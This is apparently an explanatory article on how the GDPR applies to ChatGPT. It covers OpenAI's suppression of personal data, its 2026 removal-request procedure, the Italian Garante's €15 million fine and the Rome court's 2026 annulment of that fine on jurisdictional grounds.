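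Training is a better place to draw the line. The resulting parameters do not contain a readable copy of each article, and no engineer can point to the ones that hold the nurse's bankruptcy. But if ChatGPT can tell a stranger about the bankruptcy without looking it up, the information must have survived in some form. The EDPB later took much the same view in Opinion 28/2024 and refused to treat every trained model as anonymous.

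OpenAI could make a stronger case by comparing ChatGPT with a search engine. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Google that people can have certain links removed from the results for their name, even if the linked pages stay online. If the harm comes from strangers typing in a name and reading something damaging, blocking the answer prevents most of it. OpenAI's current criteria for removal, which refer to inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant information, closely resemble those in the ruling.

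The comparison is limited because Google did not control the newspaper's website, while OpenAI controls its model. After suppression, OpenAI keeps running a model that may still contain the information, and the person has to trust that the block will work when someone asks in another language or indirectly. Suppression still seems to me a reasonable way to honour an objection to ChatGPT's answers.

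 It is harder to call it erasure, since Article 17 is about deleting the data themselves.

Suppression can also remove too much. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had falsely linked Turley to a sexual harassment scandal, citing a Washington Post article that never existed. Turley told the news site 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Legal risk is a more likely explanation for these two blocks than GDPR requests. Such a crude filter stops the false story, but it also hides the professor's real work and affects everyone else with the same name.

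### Making a request in 2026

OpenAI now takes these requests through its privacy portal, and OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* sets out the procedure. People can apply whether or not they have an account, and an authorised representative can apply for them. They choose "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" and then provide:

- the personal details that appear in the answers, such as a name or phone number
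- links to the specific chats in which they appear
- detailed reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued document
- a contact email address

OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, whether it comes from an official register, and what harm it could do. Information about someone who was a child at the time generally gets more protection. For criminal allegations, OpenAI may look at whether ChatGPT's answer reflects how the case ended. No single factor is decisive, although a strong one can outweigh several others.

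The nurse would have a fairly good case, because her bankruptcy is old and she has no public role. Schrems could prove his date of birth with the same document that proves his identity, and OpenAI says that clearly incorrect information may weigh in favour of removal. A person accused of a crime that never happened may find it harder, because OpenAI asks for reliable supporting evidence and few people have a document showing that they did not commit a crime. OpenAI also says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts.

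The procedure is also much more demanding than the one for users. Users can stop OpenAI from training on their new chats by turning off a setting, without giving a reason. Someone who has never used ChatGPT has to obtain a chat that mentions them, explain what is wrong with it and send OpenAI identification. Some proof of identity is necessary, or anyone could have a politician's record removed. The demand for detailed reasons is more questionable, because once someone objects on the basis of their situation, the company has to justify continuing to use their data.

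On this help page, OpenAI promises only to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses. It does not repeat its 2024 statement to the Garante about filtering the data from future training.

ChatGPT can now also search the web while it answers. If it repeats a false claim from a website and cites the page, the person it concerns can see where the error came from and ask the site to fix it. OpenAI advises applicants to include the addresses of such pages in their requests. Removing information from ChatGPT does not remove it from those pages or from search engines, so the nurse would have to approach the newspaper and Google separately. If OpenAI turns her down, she can complain to the Garante, though the DPC is now OpenAI's lead authority.

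## The 2024 fine and its annulment in 2026

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned to Italy. It sent OpenAI questions in April and October 2023, and on 26 January 2024 it brought six charges. OpenAI answered in writing on 11 March and at a hearing in April. On 2 November 2024 the Garante's board adopted decision no. 755, which it announced on 20 December. The board fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

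Apart from a charge about an earlier information campaign, the case covered only OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023, the day of the emergency order. The Garante therefore did not decide whether the forms and settings of April 2023 were good enough. In its decision, it listed some later improvements, including the rewritten notices and the age gate, as reasons for a lower fine, but did not mention the objection forms.

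### The findings about ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI argued that the GDPR applied to it only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT, which it said it had released as a research preview without expecting a mass audience. The Garante replied that the GDPR's application depends on the company's intention to offer a service, and that OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use one online for the whole world. It therefore applied the GDPR from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. It found that OpenAI had told neither users nor non-users that it used personal data to train its models, but did not decide whether the company had lawfully collected web text before the launch.

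The simplest finding concerned the leak of March 2023. A company must normally report a leak of personal data to the competent authority within 72 hours. OpenAI told Ireland's DPC in time, on 23 March, and gave the number of people potentially affected in each EU country. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and said it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would inform the other authorities. The Garante answered that OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so it should have reported the leak to the authority of every country with affected users.

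The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. It did not find that OpenAI had no valid basis, although many summaries suggest it did. OpenAI and its outside lawyers started work on an assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI described this draft as covering training on ChatGPT conversations, which leaves training on web text unexplained. In November 2023, it gave the Garante a separate, undated assessment of its legitimate interest.

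The Garante regarded this as more than a paperwork fault because people who don't know that a company relies on legitimate interest don't know that they can object. That is a fair criticism of the notices, but a late document does not show that the training was unlawful. The Garante left that question to the DPC because OpenAI was still relying on legitimate interest.

OpenAI defended its notices by pointing to more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications since 2016, some of which described how it trained its models on public web data. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them. It also found the argument hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it was surprised by ChatGPT's success, since few people outside the field would have been reading a specialised research company's papers.

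OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification and that it had added checks voluntarily. It also said that the GDPR's rule on children's consent did not apply, because it provided ChatGPT under a contract and did not rely on consent. The Garante accepted this last argument and dropped that part of the charge. However, OpenAI's terms required 13- to 17-year-olds to have a parent's permission, and the Garante found that without any check, OpenAI could not show that its contracts with them were valid.

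### The information campaign of May 2023

The last of the Garante's nine conditions from April 2023 was a campaign to tell the public about the training and the right to erasure. On 15 May, the deadline, OpenAI reported that *La Repubblica* had published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The company said it had also bought space in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, added a page to its website and begun work on an educational video, which it hoped to release with the Garante.

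OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the Garante beforehand, and it had not used radio or television. On 18 May the authority strongly objected. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio, but on 22 June the Garante judged the plans unlikely to reach enough people and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding. In early 2023 it had fewer than 400 employees, no marketing department, and five weeks to organise the campaign. It thought the April order had already settled the campaign's main points. These are good reasons for a modest campaign, but they don't explain why OpenAI did not send the Garante a draft.

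### How the Garante reached €15 million

| Violation | When the Garante considered it complete | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis before launch, deficient notices and no age checks | 30 November 2022 | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5,680,000 |
| Inaccurate answers about people | Still continuing, so it sent the file to the DPC | None |

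The Garante set a single amount for the three launch violations because it saw them as one course of conduct. It considered the violations serious because ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and the training could have used data about anyone in Italy whose information was on the web. It also found OpenAI grossly negligent for launching a worldwide service without minimum safeguards. The Garante gave the leak little weight because it affected few people and OpenAI fixed it quickly.

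The total fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about €948 million. More than a third of it was for shortcomings in the information campaign, which the Garante pointed out was the only notice non-users had received. Cross-Border Data Forum questioned the overall amount, which was not far below the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance, but thought the underlying violations were difficult to contest.

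### One lead authority for the whole EU

The one-stop-shop gives a company established in the EU a single lead authority when its processing affects people in several member states. That authority makes the binding decisions in cooperation with the other authorities concerned.

OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the DPC formally recognised it as an EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Italian charges. The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains an establishment in the middle of a case. The EDPB had addressed this in its Opinion 8/2019, which is not binding but guides authorities and courts. Under the opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority, but a change after a final decision makes no difference.

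The Garante thought this applied only to violations still going on when the establishment appeared, so it sent the DPC the questions of accuracy and legitimate interest. It kept the violations it considered complete before 15 February 2024, reasoning that no lead authority had existed when OpenAI committed them.

### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. Instead, it challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, raising ten objections. The challenge automatically suspended the new campaign, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

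Judge Damiana Colla decided the case on the first objection alone, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to rule. In the judgment of 18 March (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), she accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings in January 2024, but held that it should have transferred the case as soon as the DPC recognised the Irish subsidiary.

The Garante had relied on a passage in Opinion 8/2019 stating that the questions it covers "mainly" concern continuing or repeated violations. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the passage as an observation about probability, since a company's establishment is more likely to change during a long violation. Her test was whether an authority had already taken a final decision, and the Garante took its decision more than eight months after the change.

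She also thought the Garante's distinction would work badly in practice. It is not always clear whether a violation has ended, so companies and authorities could not be sure which authority was in charge. A court would have to examine the substance of each violation to find out whether the right authority had acted. One case could also be divided between several authorities, as happened here.

The Garante's decision partly supports her worry about uncertainty, because its inconsistent dating of the launch violations shows that such labels can be unstable. It dated the violations to a single day, 30 November 2022, but when it assessed their seriousness, it treated them as having lasted until 30 March 2023 and ended only because of its emergency order. Either way, they were over before February 2024, so under its own test the Garante would still have kept them.

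The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of a violation should determine which authority handles it. Colla replied that the rules had stayed the same and only the facts had changed. She found that no exception to the one-stop-shop applied, including those for purely local cases and urgent provisional measures. She also noted that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to the DPC.

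According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce wrote in a footnote to its May 2024 report that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing violations. Colla did not mention this footnote. The taskforce did not say what should happen to completed violations, but its wording is closer to the Garante's distinction than to Colla's reading.

OpenAI had asked the court to strike out the fine and the campaign order. Colla annulled the whole decision and left the other nine objections undecided. As a result, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI documented its legal basis too late, whether its notices were deficient, whether it had to check ages or whether €15 million was too much.

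### Legal certainty or a way to escape?

*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, defends the judgment as a clear rule about timing. Until a company has a recognised EU establishment, any national authority may act against it. Afterwards the case goes to the lead authority, unless another authority has already taken a final decision. Both sides can tell which authority is responsible by comparing two dates. But the firm also describes the choice of country and the speed of recognition as a strategic lever for companies, which is close to what the judgment's critics fear.

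The court's full reasons became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. A week later, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised them in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), arguing that Colla took the case away from the Garante without showing that Ireland could take it over. The DPC's power comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, which the DPC recognised only after the launch violations had ended. The DPC may therefore be unable to punish those violations either, which would leave nobody who can.

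Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that has no EU establishment and faces investigations by a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek gained a recognised EU establishment a month before the first fine, all those authorities would lose jurisdiction over their cases, and the new lead authority might have no power over what DeepSeek had done earlier. Christakis and Monga consider the law unsettled enough that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

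Colla did leave a gap. The EDPB's opinion partly fills it, because the board expects the lead authority to continue a transferred case and allows it to use the evidence already collected, which would make little sense if the authority had to ignore everything that happened before it took over. But the opinion cannot give the DPC a power that the GDPR does not, and the board may not have been thinking of violations that had already ended. The question will probably stay open until the DPC tries to penalise OpenAI for the launch or a court refers it to the Court of Justice.

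The judgment let OpenAI escape the fine, but OpenAI did not set up its Irish subsidiary in reaction to the Italian case, since it did so six days before the Garante's emergency order. National authorities can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, even against a company whose lead authority is elsewhere, so an emergency restriction like the one of March 2023 remains possible. But an authority can lose the chance to finish a long investigation with a fine. On Colla's reasoning, the Garante would have kept this case if it had decided it before 15 February 2024.

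### The case in late 2026

The day after the judgment, the Garante could not say whether it would appeal, because it had not seen the court's reasons. There seems to be no public report of an appeal since. On its website, the Garante has replaced decision no. 755 with a notice that the text is "temporarily removed". This suggests that it may want to restore the decision, but does not show that it has appealed.

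The DPC's position is also unclear. ADVANT Nctm presumes that the DPC will now deal with the annulled findings as well as the questions the Garante referred to it. As of early December 2026, the DPC appears not to have published a decision on OpenAI or announced a formal inquiry. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another authority told the writer for Cross-Border Data Forum that its own OpenAI decision was ready, but by March 2026 no authority besides the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

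Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has often preferred to get companies to change their plans. In 2024 Meta paused its training on Europeans' public posts after talks with the DPC, and resumed a year later with better notices and objection forms. The DPC also went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, has chapters on legal basis and the right to object.

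The Data Protection Commission's latest intervention concerns AI agents that people connect to their email and messages. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, the DPC announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private communications obtained this way. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation are unlikely to know about it. The DPC did not name the companies or mention the Italian file. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, so it does not appear to be demanding consent for all training. It has not yet said whether OpenAI's opt-out is enough.
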